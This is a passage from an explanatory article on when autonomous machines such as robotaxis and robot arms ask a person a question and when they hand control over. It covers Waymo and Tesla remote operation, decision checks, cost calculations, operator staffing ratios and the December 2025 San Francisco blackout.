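| Speed when control begins | 2 mph or less | Stopped |
| Maximum speed | 10 mph | 2 mph |
| Steering | Operator steers | Fixed angles |
| Use on public roads | Yes, including three reported crashes | None by February 2026 |

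A low speed limit reduces the effect of network delay. At the typical delay for Waymo's agents in the United States, a car going 10 mph would move about 1.3 metres before it received a command based on the latest picture, while a car going 2 mph would move only 27 centimetres.

But a speed limit makes crashes less severe without necessarily preventing them. In July 2025, a Tesla operator took control of a car that would not move forward and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla's crash reports only cover crashes, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision would be true however good the operators were. Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a crash.

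Waymo's tool gives the operator fewer ways to make a mistake, but it also solves fewer problems. Fixed steering angles would not get a car out of a dead-end road. Only specially trained members of Waymo's Event Response Team may use the tool. They are the company's most experienced remote assistants, and all work in the United States. Most of their work involves no driving. They respond to collisions, talk to passengers and the police, and arrange towing.

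A time limit could work alongside these restrictions. For example, an operator might get control for 60 seconds, after which the car would stop unless they asked for more time.

### How to hand over well

The machine should stabilise the situation before it gives up control. Tesla's system lets an operator take direct control only when the car is stationary and the system has checked the connection and the vehicle's condition. The operator can then look around before the car moves. A surgical robot might hold still and keep its grip, because releasing the tissue could cause harm.

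Next, the machine should tell the person whether its sensing, planning or movement has failed, because a person who expects a planning problem may trust a sensor that has stopped working. It should also list what still works, such as automatic braking.

Authority has to pass at a definite moment, and everyone involved should know when. Otherwise people and software may keep taking control from each other, as in Chiou and colleagues' experiment. If the new driver is a stranger, the company also has to check who they are. The handover on I-280 was fairly clear, because Waymo's dispatchers authorised the officer before he took the wheel. In effect, they only had to decide whether he could drive the car.

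The same check went badly in Dallas in May 2026, after a deadly apartment explosion. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body camera footage of a deputy constable trying to move a Waymo that was sideways in the street. He told it to go forward and grabbed the steering wheel before the car connected him to an assistant. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. When the deputy offered to drive, the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. The deputy got in and moved the car about three and a half minutes after the encounter began. Waymo said the car had been yielding during a three-point turn and that other vehicles could still pass.

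Checking someone's identity before giving them a car is reasonable, since a thief could claim to be a police officer. But the company could agree on a faster method with emergency services in advance, such as a code that their dispatchers can confirm, and record the badge number afterwards.

In July 2026, the US road safety regulator identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers and told companies to find a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). New rules in Texas require companies to have emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

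Finally, a handover needs an agreed way to end. The CoBot's "done" button is a simple one. On I-280, the officer parked the car away from the freeway and Waymo had it towed, so nobody had to restart the automated system in the middle of an evacuation. If the machine takes the task back, it should first check that its sensors work and that it has a plan it can carry out from its new position. Otherwise it may hand the task over again a few metres later.

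For a car facing the wrong way on a closed freeway, the message to an authorised driver might be: "The car has stopped. It cannot plan a route against the normal direction of traffic. Its cameras and automatic braking are working. Press 'take control' to drive. Park at the next exit, then press 'finished'. The car will stay parked until a technician has checked it."

### When nobody can take over in time

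A machine that needs a handover may not get one, because the connection may fail or the person may still be trying to understand the scene when something has to happen. The machine therefore has to be able to reach safety on its own, as Aurora requires of its trucks when no specialist responds. According to Waymo's letter, its cars alert an operator after a collision but are designed to pull over even if the operator doesn't confirm the collision. If a Motional car loses its connection while getting help, it is supposed to move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop.

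Stopping is not always safe. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that the car reversed through a gate arm to get clear as a train approached. It damaged the barrier, but a rule to stop and wait for a person would have left the car in front of the train.

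If a machine can't reliably get itself to safety in some places, a remote operator is a poor substitute, and it may be better to keep the machine out of those places. Austin officials expect companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergency scenes, but on the night of the shooting Waymo closed a much smaller area to its cars. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, including the rolling road block. The company then suspended freeway trips across the country.

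## How should a designer choose between a question and a handover?

A designer can start by considering whether the machine could finish the task safely if a person immediately gave it a perfect answer. If so, the machine should ask the question. Otherwise, it should hand the task over or stop.

Motional's car in the blocked pick-up lane passes the test, and the Waymo on the closed freeway fails it.

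The test assumes a perfect answer, so that the result depends only on what the machine can do, not on how confident it is. A robot that can't tell which of two mugs its owner wants still passes if it can fetch either, while a robot whose gripper is too narrow for the mug fails. Operators are sometimes slow or wrong, and a designer has to allow for that later.

### Six checks

"Finish safely" covers several conditions, and a designer can check them in order.

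1. Time. Can a person respond before the machine has to act? If not, the machine should enter its safe waiting state by itself and make the other checks from there.
2. Sensing. Can the machine trust its picture of the scene? If a fault affects everything it does next, it should hand over or stop. If it doubts only one object, it can ask about that object.
3. Capability. Given the right answer, does the machine have a plan that usually works? If not, it should hand over or stop.
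4. Separability. Can the person make the judgement once, before the machine moves? If each movement changes the next judgement, the person needs the controls.
5. Authority. May the machine act on the answer, and may this operator give it? If a person has to perform a step, the machine should hand over that step.
6. Default. What will the machine do if nobody responds? The designer should settle this before the machine sends any request.

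Doing the checks in this order saves work because a failed check can make later ones pointless. A machine with faulty sensors can't reliably tell what it can do, and nobody needs to approve a plan that would not work.

It is better to measure a machine's capability than to guess it. A designer can take recorded cases, give the machine the correct answer in simulation and count how often it still fails. Jiang and colleagues used a related method to test whether help benefited their exploring robot. They replayed 40 moments in simulation, once with a simulated person's help and once without, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

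For cars, the best guide to separability is a workshop reported in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*. Eight specialists watched simulated recordings of five stuck cars and ranked six ways of helping each one.

| Why the car is stuck | What the specialists ranked first |
|---|---|
| It detects an object that isn't there | Correcting what the car perceives |
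| Roadworks have changed the lanes | Shared control |
| It is giving way to a badly parked car at a junction | Correcting what the car perceives |
| A parked car blocks the lane beside a solid centre line | Correcting what the car perceives, or choosing a path (tied) |
| It has to turn left across busy traffic | Shared control |

Half of the specialists thought that correcting the car's perception could not solve the left turn. The car had already detected the traffic, so it was unclear what there was to correct. They preferred remote driving when the problem changes as the car moves, when the driver has to negotiate with other road users, or when the car needs several decisions in a row. They preferred assistance when the problem is static, clearly defined and easy to see. These are opinions based on videos, and some specialists worked for companies that sell remote operation, but the pattern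 fits the idea of separability, because whether to cross a solid line is one decision, while a turn through traffic requires a new judgement whenever a gap opens or closes.

Authority can be unclear even when the operator only presses a button. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a category called remote intervention, in which a person overrides the automated system without driving, for example by releasing a car to continue its trip, ordering it to stop or switching its system off. A car can check "the lane is clear" against its own sensor readings, but "go" may be an order. If the same "yes" button can mean either, the operator may think they are describing the scene when they are overriding a safety check.

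The default also needs more thought than "stop and wait". In many of the incidents in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), emergency workers had to contact remote assistance or disable a stopped vehicle themselves. A handover may be unavailable when the machine needs one. Hans and Walter generally favour remote driving, but they accept that it needs a fast, stable connection, while assistance can tolerate short interruptions on remote stretches of highway.

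### Comparing the costs

The checks settle the clear cases. In many others, the machine has a plan that works only some of the time, and the designer has to compare the expected burden of each option. The numbers in the following example are invented and could be read as minutes of somebody's time.

Suppose that a wrong outcome costs 100 and the machine has three choices.

- It can act on a guess that is right 70% of the time. The expected cost is 0.30 × 100, or 30.
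- It can ask. The interruption costs 2 and the person answers wrongly 3% of the time, so the expected cost is 2 + 3, or 5.
- It can hand over. This costs 20 and goes wrong 1% of the time, so the expected cost is 20 + 1, or 21.

Asking wins easily, but only because the calculation assumes that the machine always succeeds once it has the right answer. Let f be the probability that it fails even then. A good outcome requires a right answer and a successful attempt, so

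cost of asking = 2 + 100 × [1 − 0.97 × (1 − f)].

If the machine would fail 80% of the time, asking costs about 83, far more than the handover. The two cost the same when the failure rate, f, is about 16.5%.

For other numbers, let L be the cost of a wrong outcome, q the cost of a question, e the error rate of answers, h the cost of a handover and d its error rate. The break-even failure rate is

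f* = 1 − [1 − d − (h − q)/L] / (1 − e).

The machine should ask a question if its failure rate is below f* and hand over the task if the rate is above f*. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.5% |
| A handover costs 40 instead of 20 | 37.1% |
| Handovers go wrong 10% of the time instead of 1% | 25.8% |
| A question costs 10 instead of 2 | 8.2% |
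| Answers are wrong 10% of the time instead of 3% | 10.0% |
| A wrong outcome costs 50 instead of 100 | 35.1% |
| A wrong outcome costs 1,000 instead of 100 | None, since a handover is always cheaper |

In the last row, asking costs 32 and handing over costs 30, even if the machine never fails. When a mistake is serious enough, the person's time hardly matters and the error rates decide the result. Handing over costs less here because the example gives it a 1% error rate, but dangerous tasks don't always call for a handover. A remote driver who steers through a delayed video picture may make more mistakes than someone answering a question, so a designer needs to measure both rates.

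The error rate for answers should also include cases where the person is right but the machine misunderstands. In tests by Pathak and Krishna, one model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified the cause of a failure 79% of the time when a simulated person named it in the same words as the model's list of options, but only 54% of the time when the person used everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". A second model had a similar drop, while two others were largely unaffected. In the invented example, if at least 19% of answers mislead the machine, a handover is the better choice even when the machine otherwise never fails. Having the person choose from buttons may therefore be safer than accepting free text.

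The comparison should also include abandoning the task. If that costs 15, perhaps because a parcel arrives a day late, it is better than a handover that costs 21.

### A robot that checks its own plans first

The failure rate in the formula depends on the scene, so an average from past cases may not predict the next one well. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering to build a robot that estimates, before it moves, whether any of its plans would work. The policy is a learned program that turns camera images into movements, and steering means choosing among the movements it proposes.

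Suppose the user says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole."

1. The policy proposes ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras will see, works out where each sequence would lead.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system groups descriptions that mean the same thing.
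4. The system adds "none of the above" to the list.
5. The model lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning. It then scores the options under each meaning and combines the scores.
6. Conformal prediction, the method that KnowNo used, turns the scores into a prediction set. The researchers calibrated it on 80 example instructions, with a permitted error rate of 15%.

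If one action remains in the set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks again. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests physical intervention, and a person steers the arm with a handheld controller before returning control to the robot. This is a full handover, though it may last only part of the task.

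The fifth step makes the robot less likely to overlook its own limits. Suppose that all ten sequences put the block in the right-hand hole. If the model just picks the best option, it tends to choose that hole. If it first takes into account that the user may be left-handed, some of the probability goes to "none of the above". The set may then contain both the right-hand hole and "none", so the robot asks the user a quick question. If the user turns out to be left-handed, only "none" should remain, and the robot requests help by handing over the task.

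Each option describes the likely result of the robot's own movements, so the method, unlike KnowNo, covers capability as well as ambiguity. But it relies on the predictions, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the block will go in, the robot will not detect that it needs help. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions and descriptions are accurate, and they attribute weaker results on the harder tasks partly to the difficulty of simulating precise contact.

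### How often people had to intervene

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a physical robot arm and one in simulation. The arm put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty", and inserted a small table leg into one of two holes. The simulated task was to place a square nut on a peg. Each task had 40 trials, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones such as "just put the cup away".

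The study compared its method with two in which a robot learns from people's corrections. With HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they think it necessary. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests a takeover when several versions of its policy disagree about how to move. The intervention rate is the share of steps in a trial in which a person intervenes, averaged over the trials.

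| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger probably requested so much help because its policies can disagree about how to move even when each would succeed. For example, there are many good ways to grasp a cup, and each policy may choose a different one.

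The comparison with HG-DAgger is less certain, because Yuan and colleagues count a clarification question as a single step of human effort. Suppose that a trial lasts 200 steps and the robot asks one question in each ambiguous trial. If answering took as much effort as 17 steps of steering, the rate on the cup task would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, matching HG-DAgger's. On the block task, 5 steps would remove the advantage. If the arm takes ten steps a second, these efforts would last 1.7 seconds and half a second, and few people can read and answer a question that quickly. The advantage over EnsembleDAgger is more robust, because on the same assumptions each answer would have to take about 4 seconds of effort on the cup task, or 8.5 on the block task, to cancel it.

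On the other hand, the measure leaves out the work of watching the robot. A person using HG-DAgger has to monitor every trial to know when to step in, while a person using policy steering can do something else until the robot asks. If the measure counted both the watching and the full effort of answering, it might well favour policy steering by more than the published figures do.

In scoring their household robots, He and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. They counted each question as equivalent to a whole step of the task, and a step lasted an hour in their simulation. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a designer comparing questions with handovers should time people doing both.

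The evidence on incapability, the reason for requesting a handover, is also limited to a few examples. Among the 20 test cases with clear instructions on the real robot, the policy had no suitable grasp in one case and no suitable way to place the object in five.

There is better evidence that the questions themselves helped. On the cup task, an earlier version of policy steering that never asked took a wrong action in 8 of the 20 ambiguous trials, compared with 2 for the version that could ask.

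### What retraining added

A handover can also provide training data that helps the robot do the task alone next time. Yuan and colleagues recorded how people's movements differed from those the policy would have made, and trained a small network to predict the correction. A second network determined when to apply it. When the robot returned to work, half of its ten proposals could include corrections and half came from the original policy, to preserve what it already did well. The researchers then recalibrated the system.

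In the ambiguous trials on the real robot, retraining raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on both tasks, but the full results for the cup task are more mixed.

| Cup task, 40 trials | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | 34 |
| Wrong action | 3 | 6 |
| Stopped and requested help | 7 | 0 |

The robot succeeded more often, but it took twice as many wrong actions and no longer requested help. With such small numbers this may be chance, and in the simulated task wrong actions fell from 6 to 4. But a designer who looked only at the number of requests would have considered the result a complete success.

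After retraining, HG-DAgger succeeded in 21 of the 40 cup trials and EnsembleDAgger in 18, compared with 14 for the original policy. Policy steering succeeded in 34, but it had already reached 30 before retraining by choosing among its proposals and asking questions. Retraining therefore added four successes to policy steering and seven to HG-DAgger. Policy steering had fewer failures left to correct, so these figures don't show whether the robot learned more or less from its interventions than from HG-DAgger's.

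Whether teaching a robot is worth the effort depends on how often the task will recur. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that decides which tasks a robot should learn and which to leave to a person. In one of the paper's simulations, the person's effort counts as 80 units for doing a task, 100 for teaching it and 20 for stating a preference, and each task the robot does counts as 10. Teaching the robot to handle one kind of object and telling it where the object goes therefore takes 120 units, plus 10 each time the robot does the task, compared with 80 each time the person does it. The person should do a task that occurs once, but teaching gives a lower total if it occurs twice. If teaching counts as 200 units, the task has to occur four times.

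COIL asks about preferences only for tasks that the robot will do itself. Asking where a mug goes is pointless if the person will put it away. In four runs with real objects on a conveyor belt, COIL asked for a preference 1.5 times per run on average, while a competing method that asked whenever it was unsure did so 14 times. COIL's total cost was also lower, at 870 compared with 1,075. The planner must be given the upcoming tasks in advance, which is easier in a factory than in a home.

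### Escalating from a question to a handover

A machine doesn't have to make the right choice first time if a wrong one does little harm. The cost example assumed that a failed attempt always costs 100. Suppose instead that a machine that can't complete the right plan notices this, stops safely and hands over, having wasted 5. A wrong answer still costs 100. Asking first then costs

5 + 0.97 × f × (5 + 21),

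and it is cheaper than an immediate handover until the machine's failure rate reaches about 63%, instead of 16.5%. Asking first is therefore a good policy for a robot that can put a cup down and admit failure. It is a bad one for a car that might get stuck on a railway crossing.

The machine can also ask a person to approve a plan, which is a step between a question and a handover. A car at unexpected roadworks might first ask an operator whether the cones close its lane. If the operator can't tell, or the answer doesn't help the car find a usable path, the car can show its best plan for the operator to approve or replace. If that fails too, the operator can drive the car past the roadworks at low speed. At each stage the car should pass on what it has already asked and tried, so that the next person doesn't repeat it. It should also skip stages that can't help, such as asking for approval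 when it has no plan.

The operator should be able to escalate as well, because the machine may not recognise that it is incapable. In the process that experts describe in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator chooses between assistance and driving. Before the car drives itself again, it checks that its confidence is high enough, and the operator keeps watching for a while in case of problems. Little research has explored how to switch smoothly without first bringing the car to a safe stop, so for now a designer should expect most escalations to begin from a standstill.

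A designer must also decide what the robot does when the person doesn't answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version could ask its user whether they would attend a meeting, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit expired. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each.

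One solution is to plan the whole sequence in advance. An assistant might ask the user, wait for an answer, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time, ask again, and decide alone only if the user still hasn't answered. A car can similarly gain time by moving out of traffic before it asks again.

A machine should wait for an answer only while waiting is worth more than it costs. With the invented costs from earlier, acting on a guess costs 30, while acting on an answer costs 3 once the machine has sent the question, so an answer saves 27. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will reply in the next minute, waiting that minute is worth 2.7, and the machine should wait if the minute costs less than that. A car in a parking bay may be able to wait a long time, but a car in front of an ambulance should escalate at once.

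*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests similar strategies for software agents, which would also have to consider whether an action is reversible, what permissions they have and whether a person is available. It recommends that the system track unfinished commitments, so that a failure leads to coordination and not just another attempt by the same model.

If a person refuses to help, the robot should explain why it needs help before it asks again. In one example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a person turned down a robot's request twice, and the robot's estimate of the chance that they would help fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it was asking because it could not use scissors, which the person might not have known. The person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

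### Signs that the first choice was wrong

The clearest sign that a machine should hand over the task is a series of questions about the same obstacle. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 2 and has an independent 3% chance of a wrong answer, which carries a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is then about 19.5 for four questions and 24 for five. A handover carries a penalty of 21, so in this example the machine should hand over if it will probably need a fifth question. It should do so before asking the first four, while it can still save that effort. If the second question is about the same few metres of road as the first, the machine should estimate how many more it will need.

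Repeated requests for teaching can have the same cause. In one conveyor test, the robot could not learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface confused the cameras. With the competing method, the robot kept asking the person to teach it. With COIL, the robot lowered its estimate of the chance that teaching would work and gave all the mugs to the person. COIL calculates this estimate as successes divided by attempts, including some assumed successes and failures at the start. If it started with one of each, the estimate would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 after one failed lesson and to 1/4 after two.

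A correct answer that produces no progress is another sign that questions aren't enough. After each answer, the machine can measure whether it moves closer to its goal within a set time, much as Jiang and colleagues measured how much new ground their robot covered in the 10 seconds after an alert. If the operator confirms that the lane is open and the car still doesn't move, asking again about the lane won't help. Frequent answers of "none of these" or "a little further" are also warnings.

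A designer should also look for handovers that could have been questions. The recordings will show what each operator did after taking control. If most operators drove along a path the car had already planned, the car only needed someone to approve the path.

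## How many machines can one person serve?

A remote driver can look after only one car at a time, but one person can answer questions for many, because each car needs help only briefly before it drives on. The number depends on how often the cars send questions, how long each answer takes, and whether the questions arrive at different times or all at once.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person is busy each time the robot needs them. The formula is

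fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the person sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Suppose it usually drives for 60 seconds, and the person takes 20 seconds to choose a new direction. The fan-out is (60 + 20) ÷ 20, or 4, because the person can help three other robots while the first one drives. With continuous remote control, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1.

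The formula can also be used in reverse to find the interaction time. Most of those 20 seconds are spent looking and thinking, which an observer can't time with a stopwatch. Researchers can instead give someone more robots than they can handle, count how many are working at each moment, and calculate the interaction time from the average. Olsen and Wood used the formula this way in *Fan-out*.

A high neglect time isn't always useful. A robot driving at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next rock, so the person can neglect it for twice as long, but it also takes twice as long to reach its destination.

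The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with another. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out that the formula also ignores false alarms. There also has to be enough work for all the robots. Olsen and Goodrich note that a third robot doesn't help if there are only two targets to reach, and that robots starting in the same corner get in each other's way.

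Interaction time also tends to rise as one person takes on more robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving it instructions. Software can do the choosing, but not always well. For example, if it shows a security guard whichever camera detects the most movement, it will show trees on a windy night. Understanding the situation is harder to automate, and Olsen and Goodrich think it probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Software assigns requests to Waymo's agents, so they don't have to choose, but they may have to make sense of a different street every time.

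### A fleet of 3,000 cars

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road, each car sends one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 90,000 seconds of work an hour. One person can provide 3,600, so 25 people are busy on average. The table compares this case with two other invented ones.

| What each car needs in an hour | Cars per person | People busy on average |
|---|---|---|
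| One 30-second answer | 120 | 25 |
| Three 30-second answers | 40 | 75 |
| Ten minutes of remote driving | 6 | 500 |

One spell of remote driving an hour takes 20 times as many people as one question an hour.

A company that needs 25 people on average should have more than 25 on duty, because some requests will overlap by chance. If the cars ask independently of each other, the number of people needed varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, so with 40 people on duty a car would rarely have to wait. In a small fleet, demand varies more relative to its average. A company with 120 cars needs one person on average, but about a quarter of the time at least two cars would need that person at once.

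With 70 people on duty, the company can answer 8,400 questions an hour. If each car asks three times an hour, 9,000 questions arrive, and the agents fall behind by 600 an hour. After one hour, a car with a new question would wait more than four minutes.

That assumes the cars keep driving and asking questions while they wait. If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, it can't send another question while it waits. The queue then levels off and the agents can keep up, but only because about 200 cars are standing still.

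### Seventy agents

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Roughly half of its agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo must have had far more than 70 agents in total, since keeping 70 on duty day and night takes at least 294 people working 40 hours a week.

The fleet has grown since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, but this is an outside estimate. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, wrote in September that Waymo was not disclosing exact fleet sizes. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover about 60 vehicles, but the number of agents may have changed too.

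The ratio of agents to cars does not show how often the cars request help. If 70 agents worked without a pause and took 30 seconds per answer, they could handle 2.8 requests per hour for each of the 3,000 cars. If they were idle nine-tenths of the time, they would handle 0.28. Some of the cars are parked or charging at any moment, and some of the agents belong to the Event Response Team, which has other duties.

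Waymo's other figures give a more useful limit on how long agents can spend on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides in that time. That averages less than two minutes per ride, even if the agents never rest. Agents therefore can't be driving the cars for most of each trip, but they could be answering several questions on each one.

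All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey refused to say how often their vehicles need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told the senator in a letter that the figure is a trade secret. It added that the raw number of requests would reveal little about its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. May Mobility said that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead.

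These are fair objections to publishing a raw count, but a company could instead report how many answers its agents gave per thousand miles and how long they spent on them. Waymo says its request rate per mile has fallen materially over time. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it without such figures.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

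The first traffic lights went dark at about noon. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and they had no notable problems for the first few hours. But sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it should cross and waited for the reply, which usually came promptly.

At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park or return the cars.

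It isn't entirely clear why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the outage had continued into the evening and that the cars were cautious at junctions with fully dark signals. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets just before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

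The figure of 1,593 counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is nearly twice as many as were in the area. The total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers, but excludes a car that blocked a junction for 90 seconds.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed most of the dark signals without a long stop.

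At least three of the Waymos that did stop hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said the law requires calls to be answered within 30 seconds.

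Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential at a conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number three weeks later.

### Requests that arrive together

Crandall and Cummings (2007) studied how one operator can manage a team of robots, assuming that the robots perform independent tasks. A power failure breaks this assumption because it leaves hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at once.

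Average load is then a poor guide to staffing. Suppose 2,200 of the 3,000 cars in the earlier example still send one question an hour, but a power failure causes the other 800 to send one every three minutes. The company receives 18,200 questions in an hour and needs about 152 people to answer them. If this happens for one hour a week, the average number of people needed over the week rises only from 25 to 26.

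Stopped cars can also cause more requests by blocking the lane for the cars behind them. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and policy, pointed out in a commentary that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote agents handle each car separately. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival might spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front has gone.

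The harm from a slow reply also depends on whether the car waits for it. Waymo's cars usually keep working on a problem after asking about it, so a slow reply often does no harm. At the dark traffic signals, cars that asked for confirmation stayed where they were, so slow replies left junctions blocked. A designer who can't guarantee quick replies should minimize requests that make the car wait, or have the car look for somewhere to pull over if no reply comes.

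Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports this. The company had added the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Checks from 20 cars in an area take little staff time, but checks from 829 can overwhelm the people who answer them. However, the checks were part of the cars' software, and Waymo has changed that software as well as its emergency procedures.

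Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and its cars then send fewer requests about dark signals there. In effect, the company answers the question once for the whole region instead of having an agent answer it at each junction. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the marking would affect all the cars in the region. Each car still has to check the junction itself, since a police officer may be directing traffic.

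The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. In December, the surge began about 55 minutes before the suspension of service, so an earlier warning could have helped.

When requests surge, a company can add people or remove cars. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and will call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce during emergencies. Waymo would need a reserve of trained people to do this, because its agents must be certified for each kind of request they answer. Removing cars may be quicker, but cars already in the jam must get through it to park.

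Marking blackouts helps only with blackouts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary about both events and asked for proof that driverless vehicles can handle large-scale incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). One test would be to simulate a day when every car in a district asks the same question within ten minutes, then repeat it with different questions. An alert for any sudden rise in similar requests would cover more situations than one for dead traffic signals.

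### Answers that prevent later questions

A company can also serve more cars per person by preventing repeated requests for the same kind of help. The most specific public evidence is that the share of Motional's requests that concerned static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6%.

The table gives two invented histories that fit these percentages, to show how differently the total number of requests could have changed over the same period.

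| | 2022 | 2026, if other requests stayed level | 2026, if other requests grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about static obstacles | 900 | 6 | 60 |
| Other requests | 100 | 100 | 940 |
| Total | 1,000 | 106 | 1,000 |
| Share about static obstacles | 90% | 6% | 6% |

The agents have almost nothing left to do in the first history, while in the second they are as busy as before but with different problems. Motional's cars probably got much better at passing obstacles, as the company says, but the effect on its agents' workload could be anywhere between these two or outside them.

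The answers can help the cars improve, as when Motional reuses reviewed plans as training data. Each training example would pair a scene with a plan that a person approved or suggested. The car learns more about what to do from a correction than from an approval, but enough approvals of the same kind of plan may justify letting it proceed without asking.

Some answers can be reused more than others. "That van is parked" might help other cars on the same street for the next ten minutes. "Cones arranged like this close the lane" could help for years. A company therefore needs to record the reason for an answer as well as the answer, at least when the agent rejects the car's plan.

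A fall in requests is good news only if the cars haven't also become overconfident. In Yuan and colleagues' cup task, the robot arm stopped asking for help after retraining but took more wrong actions, so it may have become overconfident.

The workload may also fall more slowly than the number of requests, because the easy questions are likely to disappear first. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends three questions an hour: two easy ones that take 15 seconds each to answer and a hard one that takes 60. Answering them all keeps 75 people busy. If training removes both easy questions, the number of requests falls by two-thirds, but the hard questions still keep 50 people busy. Those people also lose the easy questions that gave them practice and a rest.

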